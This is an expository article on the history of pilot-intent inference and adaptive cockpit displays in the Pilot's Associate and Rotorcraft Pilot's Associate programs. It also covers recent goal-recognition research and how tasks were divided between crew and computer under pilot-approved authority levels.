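| Plan | What the pilot is doing | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | Continuing the flight after takeoff | A recent takeoff and increasing height |
| Go-around | Abandoning a landing to circle and try again | An active landing plan, followed by acceleration and a climb over the runway |
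| Gear cycling | Retracting and extending the gear until it locks | Gear that is down but does not show as locked |
| Gear-up landing | Retracting all the gear to slide along the runway on the aircraft's belly | No more than one of the three landing gear working, even after several attempts |

Just after takeoff, the program would interpret raising the gear as part of the climb. On an approach with one gear unlocked, it would infer from the same action that the pilot was cycling the gear. If two gear still failed to lock after several attempts, it would infer that the pilot was preparing for a gear-up landing.

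Some plans are impossible to distinguish at this point. If an engineer added a plan for a quieter climb near the airfield, raising the gear would fit that plan and the normal climb plan equally well. Rouse and Hammer suggested keeping a single climb plan with an attribute for whether the pilot was following the noise procedure.

A badly chosen threshold can keep the program from finding the correct explanation for a pilot's action. Suppose the rule for a normal landing requires the pilot to lower the gear below 2,000 feet above the ground. A pilot whose hydraulic system is starting to fail might lower it at 2,300 feet, because the gear may not come down later. The program would fail to recognize the landing and might treat a sensible precaution as an error. Engineers could raise the threshold, but other rules can fail too. Even a rule based on distance from the runway would fail if the pilot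 was landing on a stretch of highway missing from the program's data.

Changing a threshold also cannot make up for a missing plan or link. The original example had no plan for an arrested landing, in which a hook on the aircraft catches a wire across the runway. Pilots use this method when the aircraft is too heavy or its brakes are weak. Without that plan, the program could mistake an arrested landing for a normal one and select the wrong information. Rouse and Hammer also pointed out that in some hydraulic designs the compressed air could raise the gear once instead of lowering it. A pilot might do this to prepare for a gear-up landing, but the program could recognize this only if an engineer had linked that use of the air to a gear-up landing.

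Extra links can also cause problems. Lowering the gear is part of cycling it, so an engineer might link the action to the cycling plan. But the gear takes a few seconds to extend and lock, so the program can't determine whether it will lock when the pilot moves the lever. If it locks on the second try, the pilot's action was part of a normal landing. Rouse and Hammer proposed deleting the link so that lowering the gear would always count as part of a landing. They also suggested renaming the cycling plan "retract-and-retry".

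A failed sensor can make correct rules give the wrong answer. If the circuit for a gear light fails, the light looks the same as it would if the gear were unlocked. A program with no model of the circuit would confidently conclude that the gear was unlocked. The pilot might have other evidence, perhaps from flying past the control tower so someone could look at the gear, and decide to land while keeping weight off the suspect gear for as long as possible. Rouse and Hammer thought the system could display a message in this case, as long as it did not imply that the pilot had made a mistake.

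### What the pilot is doing and what the pilot should do

A pilot with limited engine thrust flies a faster approach and lowers the gear only after committing to land, because with the gear down a damaged aircraft may not have enough power to climb away and try again. An engineer might therefore write a rule that infers a low-thrust landing whenever an engine has a fault. This rule would be easy to add because the PA's system status program already reported engine faults.

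Rouse and Hammer called this rule incorrect because it treats interpretation as planning. Engine health matters when a planner prescribes what the pilot should do. To infer what the pilot is doing, the program needs data on how much thrust the pilot is using. A pilot with two healthy engines may be practicing a low-thrust landing, and the program should recognize that.

The distinction matters even more in the opposite case, when an engine is damaged but the pilot has not noticed and is flying a normal approach. Using the faulty rule, the associate would infer that the pilot had already begun a low-thrust landing. It would then miss the difference between what the pilot was doing and what the situation required, just when a warning would be most useful.

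This confusion also made the PA harder to test. In the replay with a retired Air Force pilot, Rouse and Hammer identified 22 problems in a 37-minute scenario. Most came from missing models or missing inputs, and only one came from a wrong numerical value. In one case, the PA proposed a formation when the intent program had failed to work out which formation the pilot and wingman were already flying. Plans could also enter the graph from the planners, and Rouse and Hammer found that planning and interpretation tended to hide each other's limitations. They would have preferred to test the interface without the planners, but the recorded data did not allow it. The test therefore found gaps in one scenario but did not measure an error rate for intent inference alone.

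### The RPA's Crew Intent Estimator

In the RPA, the Task Network held the crew's mission plan. The Crew Intent Estimator, part of the Cockpit Information Manager (CIM), compared this plan with the pilots' actions and with events outside the aircraft. It used information about the goals and side effects of tasks to infer whether the crew was still following the plan or had started something else. If they had started something else, it could revise the network.

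The estimator matched the pilot's actions to templates, which were stored patterns of behavior typical of particular tasks. Miller gave the example of a helicopter under small-arms fire. The sensors could not detect the shots, so they would not trigger the task "actions on contact". But the pilot might begin evasive maneuvers, turn the weapons toward the ground and make radio calls. Any of these actions could have another explanation, but together they fit the template for "actions on contact". The estimator could then activate the task, and the CIM could bring up the appropriate displays.

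The estimator in effect used the crew as an extra sensor, which was useful because the pilots could see, hear and feel things that the equipment missed. But the template could also match when the crew was doing something else. In a deliberate attack, for example, the crew would also maneuver and aim weapons. Miller listed distinguishing the two cases better as one of the improvements needed before the flight tests.

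The engineers built intent estimation for only this one important task in the 1998 full-mission simulations. Pilots thought it usually recognized the task but sometimes activated it by mistake, and they could correct these mistakes with buttons. The RPA simulations therefore did not show that templates could recognize the full range of a crew's intentions.

### Rules and probabilities

A pilot's actions often support several explanations to different degrees, which a rule that either applies or does not cannot represent. In 1999, the year the RPA ended, Goldman, Geib and Miller of Honeywell published *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, which presented a theory that dealt with this uncertainty directly. They were designing aids for emergencies in industrial control rooms, where the computer would also have to infer what people were doing by watching them.

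They contrasted their theory with one that Henry Kautz and James Allen had published in 1986. Kautz and Allen looked for the smallest set of plans that could explain all the observed actions. Their method could not rank a common plan above a rare one if both explained the actions equally well.

Goldman and colleagues started from how people carry out plans. A person first adopts one or more goals and chooses a method for each. The steps that are then ready to perform make up the "pending set". The person performs one, which may make further steps possible. To recognize a plan, the program considers the ways this process could have produced the observed actions. It needs probabilities for three kinds of choice: which goals the person adopts, which method they use for each, and which pending step they perform next.

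This approach can learn from actions a person does not take. In an example set on a space station, an operator opens a panel and starts a generator. These are the first two steps in both increasing the power supply and producing more oxygen, so each goal has a probability of about 64 percent. The probabilities add up to more than 100 percent because the operator may have both goals. The operator then checks the temperature and adjusts the thermostat, but does not start the oxygen generator. The probability of the power goal rises to 83 percent, and that of the oxygen goal falls to 31 percent.

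The PA's rules had no natural way to treat inaction as gradual evidence, which is partly why abandoned plans were a problem. The 1999 theory solved only part of that problem. It assumed that people choose their plans at the start of an episode, so it did not directly represent a pilot who changes plans halfway through.

The theory also distinguished the computer's actions from the operator's. Suppose an operator's first action fits plans *p* and *q* equally well, and the next step of *p* is an action with no other purpose. If the operator performs that step, the program can conclude with certainty that the operator intends *p*. But if the computer performs it to help, the probability of *p* stays at 67 percent. Without this distinction, an associate that can take over some of the pilot's tasks could act on a weak guess and then treat its own action as proof that the guess was correct.

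A short calculation for the landing gear shows how probabilities differ from rules. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a plan after the pilot takes an action:

*P(plan | action) = P(action | plan) × P(plan) / P(action)*

*P(plan)* is the probability of the plan before the action, and *P(action | plan)* is the chance of seeing the action if the pilot has that plan. *P(action)* is the total chance of seeing the action under all the plans. Suppose an aircraft is on approach, one landing gear does not show as locked, and the pilot raises the gear. **The numbers in this example are invented**, and the example assumes for simplicity that the pilot has exactly one of the four plans.

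| Plan | Probability before | Chance of raising the gear under this plan | Probability after the gear goes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gear cycling | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Go-around | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Gear-up landing | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Climb | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

For gear cycling, 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. The products for all four plans add up to 0.78, and 0.54 / 0.78 is about 0.69. The go-around has a lower chance in the third column because a pilot may leave the gear down if it was hard to lock.

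Suppose the pilot then pushes the engines to full power. If the chance of this is 0.9 under a go-around or a climb and 0.1 under the other two plans, the probability of a go-around rises to 0.64 and that of gear cycling falls to 0.25. If the pilot leaves the power alone instead, the probability of gear cycling rises to 0.86 and that of a go-around falls to 0.03. The program could wait for this second piece of evidence before rearranging the displays. A rule-based program could also check the engine power, but its rules alone would not show how much doubt remained.

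The disadvantage is that somebody has to supply the probabilities. Engineers could use ordinary flights to estimate how often pilots go around, but they would have few records of pilots responding to an unfamiliar missile attack in a damaged aircraft. Goldman and colleagues mostly assumed in their examples that all goals and methods were equally likely. They tested the examples on a working program, but presented the theory as a formal model and did not claim the program was efficient. Albrecht and Stone (2018) pointed out in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* that the number of possible explanations can also grow exponentially when actions belong to a complex hierarchy of plans. Probabilities would have given the associates a better way to handle doubt, but engineers would still have had to develop a practical program for the cockpit.

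### Intent recognition in 2025 and 2026

*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) divides the main current methods into two families. One compares a person's actions with a library of known plans, as the PA and RPA did. The other uses a planning program to generate possible plans and checks which best fits the actions. Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner introduced this second approach in 2009. Engineers using it don't have to write out every plan in advance, but they still have to describe the possible goals and what each action does.

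Researchers have begun to apply this second approach to aircraft. *Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance* (2023) proposed it for helicopter crews working with uncrewed aircraft, because an assistant that depends on a fixed plan can become useless when the situation changes. Künzel and Schulte (2024) followed this with *Plan and Goal Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance*, on a system for tactical helicopter operations. *A modified Bellman-Ford Algorithm for Application in Symbolic Optimal Control* (2025) describes a method for recognizing the current goal of a cooperating uncrewed aircraft. The method calculates a path to each available goal and compares these paths with the one the aircraft has flown so far.

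Plan libraries also remain in use. *Development and Implementation of a Pilot Intent Recognition Model* (2025) compares a pilot's button presses with standard sequences for five tasks, including avoiding bad weather and landing in low visibility. It gives each task a score:

*S = 0.4M + 0.2O + 0.4C*

For each task, *M* measures how many of its unique actions the pilot has performed, *O* how well their order fits, and *C* how much of the standard sequence they cover. The computer infers that the pilot intends to do the task with the highest score.

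Ten graduate students with flight simulation experience tested the method on a screen with 46 simulated cockpit buttons. Across 450 sequences, including some with extra actions or an unusual order, it identified the correct task 88.89 percent of the time. Order was the weakest evidence, and using it alone reduced accuracy to 79.33 percent. The result supports the old idea that a small library can work without much training data. But the students were assigned their tasks, and every sequence belonged to one of the five tasks in the library. The test did not cover the harder problem that Rouse and Hammer described, in which a pilot does something the engineers had left out.

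Large language models might help with this problem because they contain a lot of general knowledge about what people do and why. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested four models on standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages by truck. Each model received a list of possible goals and between 10 and 100 percent of the actions in a plan. It had to give each goal a probability and return the most likely one, or several if they tied. The comparison method counted "landmarks", actions that anyone pursuing a particular goal must take.

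Given all the actions, the landmark method included the correct goal in its answer 98.8 percent of the time. OpenAI's small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B reached 96.9 percent, and GPT-5.4, the company's frontier model at the time, reached 78.5 percent. The older GPT-4o stayed at about 44 percent whether it received a tenth of the actions or all of them. It could often guess a plausible goal but did not use the additional evidence.

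An associate would have to help before the pilot had finished the plan, so the results with few actions matter more for a cockpit. Given 10 percent of the actions, GPT-OSS-20B included the correct goal in its answer 67.3 percent of the time, compared with 44.8 percent for the landmark method. However, it returned nearly five goals on average, which would do little to help an associate choose a display. Gusmão and colleagues also found that models sometimes chose a single goal too confidently when others fitted equally well. They told each model to give its probabilities before its explanation, and left open whether reasoning first would improve the results. The test therefore shows a weakness in how these models combined evidence under one set of instructions, and newer models or different instructions could do better.

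These tests are also simpler than a cockpit. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) defines the usual task as finding the one correct goal in a given list, whereas a pilot can pursue several goals at once or one that is not on the list. After recognizing a goal, the computer must still decide whether to act on it. Shen, Hu and Zhang write in *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* (2026) that researchers have done little to connect goal recognition with decisions about when and how to help. The PA and RPA had to make that connection decades earlier, because their inferences controlled the displays.

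Some recent systems avoid part of the problem by using what pilots say. At airfields without a control tower, pilots announce their intentions by radio so that others can keep clear. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) converts these calls into labels, such as takeoff or landing on a particular runway, and uses them to help predict where the aircraft is going. It treats the intent as unknown if the pilot has made no call in the past ten minutes, and has separate labels for unclear calls and for intentions outside its list. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of language models on aircraft emergency procedures, the model acts as the pilot who monitors the aircraft and operates its systems. It receives instructions from the pilot who is flying, so it does not have to infer that pilot's intent from the controls.

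## How the computer chose what the crew saw

Inferring the crew's intent was useful only if it led to better displays. The PA's simulated fighter had a row of 13-inch color screens, and the pilot controlled almost everything by touching menu buttons. In the RPA, each pilot had three multifunction displays, screens that can each show any of several pages. Neither cockpit had room for all the available information, so the software had to choose what to show, where to put it and when to change it.

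### Events and plans in the Pilot's Associate

The PA could change a display because of an event or a plan. Event-based selection began with data that one of the assessment programs had marked as significant. Message experts handled these cases. Some dealt with a particular event, such as an afterburner going out, and others controlled one feature of a display, such as the range of the map. Rouse and Hammer wrote that a message expert looked much like a table of conditions and display options, so an engineer could easily see what it would do and correct it.

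Plan-based selection began with the active plans in the plan-goal graph and collected the information each plan required. The PA needed both this method and selection based on events. A pilot has to know about a compressor stall whatever the current plan is, but needs an airport's radio frequencies only because of a plan to land there, and no event in the engines or on the radar would prompt the computer to display them.

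The designers attached information to plans because there were too many possible situations to design for each one. In *Methods and Principles for Determining Task Dependent Interface Content*, a progress report to NASA on extending the PA's methods to airliners, Shalin, Geddes and Mikesell (1992) explained that display designers usually picked sample scenarios and hoped that a display designed for them would work in others. But one scenario might combine an equipment fault, a call to the airline and the ordinary work of flying, and a display tuned to that combination might suit no other. If engineers recorded the information each activity needed separately, the computer could combine it during the flight.

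Transcripts from a simulated MD-80 airliner supported this approach. Four training pilots had thought aloud as they flew takeoffs, landings and engine failures. To meet a speed restriction during a descent, they could set the autopilot to capture the speed, reduce power by hand or extend the spoilers, which are panels on the wings that add drag. The transcripts included all three methods, and each might require different information. The pilots also switched among unrelated goals in an order that would have been very difficult to script. However, the transcripts could not show that pilots would fly better with displays matched to their plans. Shalin and colleagues were still preparing an experiment to test this, with about nine airline pilots, three plans and a display tailored to each plan.

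### Information requirements

An information requirement is one item of information that a plan needs, with a description of how the pilot will use it. It does not specify a dial, a number or a symbol. In the version that Shalin and colleagues described, the description consisted of up to five ratings:

- Importance is how much the item matters when there is not enough space for everything.
- Scope is how wide a range of values the pilot must be able to see at once.
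- Resolution is how small a difference the pilot must be able to read.
- Bandwidth is how often the value changes by an amount that matters to the pilot.
- Control is how much the pilot needs to set the value as well as read it, in which case the display should be in the same place as an input device.

They gave these ratings for part of the plan to meet a speed restriction with the autopilot:

| Information | Importance | Scope | Resolution | Bandwidth | Control |
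|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot mode | 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Autopilot status | 10 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Current speed | 10 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Speed to be captured | 10 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| Current altitude | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The target speed is rated high for control because the pilot has to enter it, while the current speed is rated low because the autopilot controls it and the pilot only monitors it. If the pilot reduced power by hand, the goal would be the same, but the current speed would need higher resolution and bandwidth, and the autopilot items would matter less.

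The design of an ordinary instrument already fixes some of these choices permanently. The airspeed dial on the MD-80 gives the 10 knots between 240 and 250 as much space as the 50 knots between 250 and 300. Its designer presumably wanted one dial to serve several very different activities. A computer can redraw the dial for each activity.

The PA's knowledge base contained more than 500 information requirements, each with five to ten parameters, according to Rouse and Hammer. Engineers originally set these values, at least 2,500 in all, by hand. Researchers compared the engineers' ratings and found that they were inconsistent from person to person. Shalin and colleagues concluded that the task was too complex for people to do unaided.

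The Air Force therefore paid for a program to derive the ratings from a description of the plan. Miller, Shalin and colleagues (1992), in *Plan-based information requirements*, described a prototype called the Learning System for Information Requirements, which was meant to make this part of the knowledge base more accurate, consistent and complete, and quicker to build. Shalin and colleagues showed how it handled the right-angle turn that hides a fighter from an enemy radar:

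1. The program read a coded description of the plan and recognized the main events in it, such as holding a precise course and using the radar warning receiver.
2. It listed the information that each event required, with values that depended on the task, such as how large an error the maneuver could tolerate.
3. It added facts that did not depend on the task, such as the full range of possible altitudes.
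4. It combined these into ratings for scope, resolution and bandwidth. It never asked for a display to update faster than a person could read it.
5. If several events required the same item, it kept the highest rating of each type.

The resulting list for this maneuver had 22 items. The fighter's heading received the highest possible resolution rating, 10, because a pilot who turns slightly too far or not far enough may reappear on the radar. Thrust received only 5. The enemy aircraft's direction had a bandwidth of 9, and its identity, which seldom changes, had 2.

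A program that applies the same rules every time will be more consistent than a group of engineers, but its rules can still be wrong. By August 1992, nobody had tested the system's ratings in experiments with pilots. Preliminary work had found only very modest signs that people used some of the same factors as the system when they judged what a pilot needed.

The PA compared the requirements with the available display elements, such as dials, symbols and digital readouts, and chose elements to suit them. A digital readout, for example, gives an exact value but makes a trend harder to see. The program then assigned the chosen elements to predefined blocks of screen space, starting with the most important in the center and working outward.

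Shalin and colleagues called their version of this policy "greedy" because it tried to show as much important information from all the active plans as would fit. They thought it suited people such as pilots, who are usually well trained and know how to use the information but have little time to find and read it. Its main weakness was that it evaluated each display element separately, so it could choose two that were each good alone but hard to read side by side.

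### How the Cockpit Information Manager compared layouts

The RPA's Cockpit Information Manager (CIM) evaluated the whole arrangement together. As Miller described it, the CIM went through these steps whenever the set of active tasks changed:

1. It took the list of active tasks in order of priority and chose which pilot, or the computer, should do each one.
2. It looked up the information that each task required when done in that way, in order of importance.
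3. It matched each need to a way of presenting it, such as a symbol or a warning tone, and assigned that to a screen or an audio channel.
4. It estimated how much work each pilot would have to do with this arrangement.
5. It gave the arrangement a score based on the workload and on a record of everything undesirable about the layout.
6. If there was time, it changed some of its choices and tried to find an arrangement with a better score. When time ran out, it sent the best one so far to the programs that controlled the screens.

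Usually the best arrangement was the one already in the cockpit, and the crew saw no change.

The record in step 5 had three main kinds of entry. The first was an unmet need, such as a threat symbol hidden behind a window. The second was a broken expectation, such as a page on a different screen from the one the pilot expected. The third was instability, or too much change in the display. Fixing one problem often caused another. Moving a page might be the only way to show something new, but it also disrupted the display and could put the page somewhere unexpected. The CIM used the score to compare a small violation of one kind with a large violation of another.

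Suppose, for example, that the crew finds an enemy vehicle and decides to attack it. The copilot's screens show a sensor page, a map and a flight page with the aircraft's speed, height and attitude. The copilot now needs to choose a weapon. Layout A replaces the flight page with the weapons page. Layout B keeps all three pages and puts a small weapons window over part of the map. **The penalties and the rule of adding them together are invented.** The lower total is better.

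| Penalty | Layout A: weapons page replaces flight page | Layout B: weapons window over the map |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet needs | 2 (no flight data for the copilot) | 4 (the window hides a threat symbol) |
| Broken expectations | 0 | 3 (weapons data is not on its usual page) |
| Instability | 3 (a whole page changes) | 1 (only a window appears) |
| Workload | 3 | 5 (a small window needs more button presses) |
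| Total | 8 | 13 |

Layout A scores better, even though it changes more of what the copilot sees. If there is time for another attempt, the CIM might move the window in layout B to an emptier part of the map. That could reduce layout B's penalty for unmet needs from 4 to 1 and its total to 10, which is still worse than layout A's 8.

If the copilot had taken over the flying, losing the flight page would be much more serious, and the penalty for unmet needs in layout A might rise from 2 to 9. Layout A's total would then be 15, worse than either version of layout B, so the CIM would choose a different layout for the same attack.

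The method depends on someone choosing sensible penalties. That person has to judge how many extra button presses are as bad as one hidden missile site, because arithmetic can't settle it. If the penalty for changing the display is too low, the screens will change too often, and if it is too high, the pilot may be left with an outdated display in an emergency.

### Two minutes in the cockpit

Miller illustrated the CIM with about two minutes of a scouting mission, in which the crew meets an unexpected threat, attacks it and leaves. The scenario shows the CIM's four display behaviors: selecting pages, selecting symbols, placing windows, and panning and zooming the map.

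During ingress, the flight toward the area, the crew mainly needs to navigate. The map covers a wide area, mostly ahead of the helicopter, with little terrain detail. Its symbols include the planned route, the points the helicopter must pass through, and phase lines, which military units use to coordinate their movements.

When the threat appears, "actions on contact" becomes the active task. The crew needs to know what the threat is and how the helicopter can maneuver, so the CIM generally selects a sensor page, the map and a flight page for each pilot's three screens. It may choose differently if another high-priority task is also active.

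The CIM also changes the map, generally removing the navigation symbols and adding symbols for the threats, with outlines of the areas their weapons can reach and the areas they can see. It zooms in on the threat and the paths the helicopter might take around it, so the crew loses the view of the wider area but can see the hills and valleys that might hide the aircraft. Without the CIM, the pilots would have to make these changes by hand while trying to avoid being seen.

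If the crew decides to attack, setting up the weapons temporarily becomes more important for the copilot than monitoring the flight instruments, so the CIM may replace the copilot's flight page with a weapons page. The designers expected automatic page selection to reduce button presses, speed up the work and make the crew less likely to forget a step.

The attack also requires a position to fire from. The helicopter's targeting equipment recommends one and explains the choice in a pop-up window, with scores on nine criteria that the Army uses to judge such positions. The window is large, and if it always opened in the same place on the map, it might cover an enemy that the crew is about to fight. The CIM tries to put the window where it hides as little as possible but is still close to where the pilots expect it. If the window has to cover something, the CIM puts it over the least important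 symbols.

When the crew begins the egress, the flight out of the area after the attack, the CIM brings back the navigation symbols and widens the map. The crew has gone from navigation to combat and back in two minutes, and the CIM has adjusted the map each time.

### Why the designers kept the standard pages

The crew already knew all the pages in this scenario. The CIM chose among them and adjusted their symbols, windows and map settings, but it did not design new pages in flight. Miller wrote that a truly novel interface, generated for each situation, was "not acceptable" in a military helicopter. Military cockpits followed strict conventions for presenting information so that pilots could apply what they had learned in one aircraft to another and read a new display quickly.

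Having the computer build new pages would also have been less useful in a helicopter than in settings such as web search, where a student might ask for almost anything. A helicopter crew followed set procedures, and its information came from known sensors and fixed-format radio messages. The designers could therefore prepare suitable pages in advance and use the computer to save the pilots the time of finding them.

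Miller acknowledged that this sometimes sacrificed flexibility, and even some of the operator's autonomy, for a faster reaction. It also meant the CIM could not produce a page for a need the designers had missed. But a pilot who knows the standard pages can at least look for the missing information on another.

The PA's designers had given the computer more freedom to arrange a screen. If a program fills the space from the center outward in order of importance, an instrument's position can depend on what else the pilot is doing. This makes good use of a small screen, but it can move an instrument away from where the pilot has learned to look.

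### When a display changes while a pilot is reading it

Pilots scan their instruments in practiced patterns. Shalin and colleagues cited a 1985 study by Harris and Spady, which tracked pilots' eye movements and found that the pattern varied with the situation but centered on a "home base". The variation supported the idea of adapting displays to the task. But the scan could be so automatic that a changing display would interrupt it. A pilot might look back for the airspeed, find a weapon setting there, and have to stop and work out what had happened.

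The size of the plans in the knowledge base affects how often the display changes. If engineers divide a flight into many small plans, the active plan changes often and the display may change with it. If they use a few large plans, the display is steadier, but information can stay on the screen after the pilot has finished with it. Shalin and colleagues thought only experiments could determine the right balance.

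In *Dynamically Adaptive Interfaces*, a report for the Air Force, Bennett (1997) listed several ways an adaptive display could make performance worse. It could show irrelevant information, keep the operator from developing automatic habits or, in the worst case, remove something the operator currently needed. A missing symbol is more dangerous than an extra one because a pilot can ignore an extra symbol fairly easily but may not realize the computer has removed one. For example, if the CIM mistakenly inferred an attack, it could take away the flight page while the copilot was using it to avoid a hill.

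Bennett also ran a preliminary experiment on low-level navigation with three cockpits. One had conventional controls and displays. Another had a redesigned flight display and a control stick that used force to guide the pilot toward the best path. The third, adaptive cockpit switched between the two sets during the flight. People followed the path better with the advanced and adaptive cockpits than with the conventional one, but there were no significant differences between the advanced and adaptive cockpits. The adaptive cockpit's advantage over the conventional one may therefore have come mostly or entirely from the better equipment rather than the switching. The conventional cockpit was better than the advanced one for timing, so there was a reason to include both. A preliminary experiment could also have missed a small benefit from switching.

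Adaptive displays may be most likely to go wrong when they would be most useful. Shalin and colleagues rode in the cockpits of USAir flights and got the impression that pilots had trouble managing information only when conditions were not ideal, such as in bad weather, at an unfamiliar airport or with new equipment. A computer can easily infer the plan on a routine flight, but the pilot then needs little help finding the right page. Engineers are less likely to have included the right plan for an unusual situation, when the pilot may need more help.

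The PA's rules took too little account of how distracting a change could be. Rouse and Hammer reviewed its displays with a retired pilot and noted, among other problems, that a large change at the edge of the pilot's vision would demand attention. The CIM's penalty for instability addressed this more directly by making the computer less likely to change the screens for a small benefit. But Miller described no way for the CIM to detect which screen a pilot was reading, so the penalty could not delay a change until the pilot had looked away.

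The RPA's designers relied on making display changes predictable and letting the crew reverse them. Pilots could override the CIM's choices and use a page called TAILOR to turn off any of its display behaviors before or during a mission. In the 1998 simulations, they rated the CIM's behavior as almost always predictable. A pilot who knows that the weapons page will appear on the right-hand screen at the start of an attack can look for it there and is less likely to mistake it for the flight page it replaced.

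## How work was divided between crew and computer

The designers of both programs wanted the computer to do some of the crew's work, such as sending a report or releasing decoys, as well as display information for the pilot to act on. They therefore had to decide which tasks it could do, when it could do them and how the crew would know.

### Adaptive aiding in the Pilot's Associate

An ordinary autopilot takes a task when the pilot switches it on and keeps it until the pilot switches it off. With adaptive aiding, the computer takes tasks when the pilot is overloaded and hands them back when the workload falls. William Rouse, later one of the PA's designers, published the idea in 1976. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, quote his recollection that the first pilots who heard about it responded with anything from "thoughtful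 cautions to outright ridicule". By 1987 he found pilots quite positive but still conservative.

Carl Lizza of the Air Force and three colleagues explained how Lockheed's PA would apply the idea in a paper for the 1990 Ingolstadt workshop. Before a flight, the pilot used a program, the Mission Support Tool, to set whether the pilot or the PA would normally do various tasks at each stage of the mission. In the air, whether the PA took on a task would depend on the pilot's workload and prior authorization. A pilot might, for example, let the computer change radio frequencies on the way to the target but keep that job on the way home. Having chosen the settings, the pilot would also know what to expect from the computer, which Lizza and his colleagues considered a key to trust.

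Parasuraman and colleagues described the PA as operating by consent and placed it on a ten-level scale of automation that McDaniel published in 1988. At level 6, the computer displays an action it is about to take and waits for the pilot's agreement. At level 9, it carries out a series of actions that the pilot can watch but not change. The PA was to work roughly at level 6, except when failing to act would have immediate and dire consequences, such as when a missile was approaching.

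These two accounts agree only if permission given on the ground counts as consent. The difference matters in combat because a pilot who approves a particular action knows it is coming, while one who approved that type of action two hours earlier may not notice when the computer performs it. But reading and answering a request for every action adds to the workload that the aid was supposed to reduce.

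The pilot had more say over new plans, such as a different route. They could accept a planner's proposal, simply start carrying it out, or ignore it and do something else. For many faults and threats, the Pilot's Associate only gave information, and the pilot decided what to do.

Lizza and his colleagues noted that if tasks were divided according to workload, the pilot would "not necessarily know who is responsible for what actions" at a given moment, and they asked whether this confusion was tolerable. Human crews start with the written instructions in the flight manual and, over many flights, develop an unwritten "contract" about who does what and when. The designers hoped that the Mission Support Tool and a newer set of "Principles of Interaction" would produce something similar, and they relied on real-time tests to reveal any remaining confusion. They also wanted pilots to be able to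 tailor the PA, but thought a squadron or a flight of aircraft would be more likely to choose the settings than individual pilots.

### Legal allocations in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

The RPA had to divide work among two pilots and a computer, so each task could be assigned in several ways. Miller called an assignment "legal" if the pilots had approved it in advance. The Cockpit Information Manager (CIM) was to choose one of the legal assignments just before each task began, so the design did not depend on taking over a task a pilot had already started.

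Miller's example was the spot report, a message about the enemy that the crew sends after an unexpected contact. The pilots might approve three ways of doing it:

- The copilot writes and sends the report alone.
- The computer prepares the report, and the copilot gives final approval.
- The computer prepares and sends the report without the copilot's approval.

The pilots could also indicate a strong preference for one of these. The CIM's overall score weighed that preference against benefits such as a lighter workload. As in the earlier layout example, the penalties in this table are invented, and the option with the lowest total is chosen.

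| Who does the report | Preference penalty | Workload penalty in quiet flight | Total in quiet flight | Workload penalty in a fight | Total in a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot alone | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 14 |
| Computer, with copilot's approval | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Computer alone | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

In quiet flight, the computer drafts the report and the copilot approves it, which is the arrangement the crew prefers. In combat, even a short check takes the copilot's attention away from the weapons. The penalty for having the copilot approve the report rises to 8, so the Cockpit Information Manager (CIM) lets the computer send it without approval.

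The crew could prevent this in two ways. They could make the third arrangement illegal, so that the CIM would have to ask for approval however busy the copilot was. Or they could strengthen their preference, say by raising the penalty for the computer acting alone from 6 to 10. The CIM would then ask for approval in this fight but might not in a harder one. The difference matters because the computer would be most likely to send an unchecked report when the crew was busiest, and the crew would then be least likely to notice if the report described an enemy that was not there.

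The Navy already used a simpler form of advance permission on ships with the AEGIS combat system. As Parasuraman and colleagues described it, the ship's commander set a small number of rules, known as doctrine, to suit the ship's conditions. In one mode, AEGIS would prepare a missile when an enemy aircraft came within a certain range, but a person still had to press the fire button. In the fully automatic mode, the ship's defenses could fire without human action. The designers deliberately kept the rules few and simple so that the person setting them could understand their consequences, but this simplicity meant that AEGIS did not account for how busy its operators were. The CIM did account for workload, but a crew could not easily predict which arrangement would result, because that depended on everything else they were doing at the time.

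The CIM estimated workload from the tasks and displays it had assigned to each pilot, so it could account for a copilot who had three tasks but could not detect that the copilot was also exhausted or had misread the last message. Task allocation also remained largely a design, because the team ran out of time and money to include it in the 1998 simulation.

### How the crew corrected the computer

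A wrong inference about the crew's task could lead the CIM to change the displays or, under the full design, give work to the wrong crew member. The RPA's designers therefore put four small illuminated buttons at the upper right of each pilot's main instrument panel. Text on the buttons showed what the computer currently believed:

- the overall mission context
- the pilot's highest-priority task
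- the copilot's highest-priority task
- the highest-priority task of the associate software itself

A pilot could press the buttons to replace an inferred task with the correct one. Suppose the crew sees an enemy vehicle and decides to fly past it, but the computer infers that they are responding to the contact. Without the buttons, the pilots would have to undo the resulting changes one at a time, and the computer might make them again because it still had the wrong task. Miller and Dorneich compared correcting the task to telling a human copilot that you don't intend to attack and would like them to stop helping you do so.

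The pilots who later tried the buttons mostly found them useful. But the buttons gave only a limited picture of who was doing what, because each showed only one task. If the computer was updating a route and also sending a report, the crew would see only the one the computer ranked higher. The buttons also did not show why the computer had inferred a task, so a pilot could correct a mistake without learning its cause.

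Overrides and the TAILOR page let the crew change the computer's behavior rather than its inferences. A pilot could reverse a single choice by calling up a different page, or use TAILOR to stop automatic zooming while keeping automatic page selection. But turning off automatic zooming removed the good zooms along with the bad ones. Looking back in 2006, Miller and Dorneich called an off switch a particularly coarse form of control. They suggested more precise ones, such as warning the operator before a change, reporting it afterward and providing a quick way back to the previous display.

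### British and German designs

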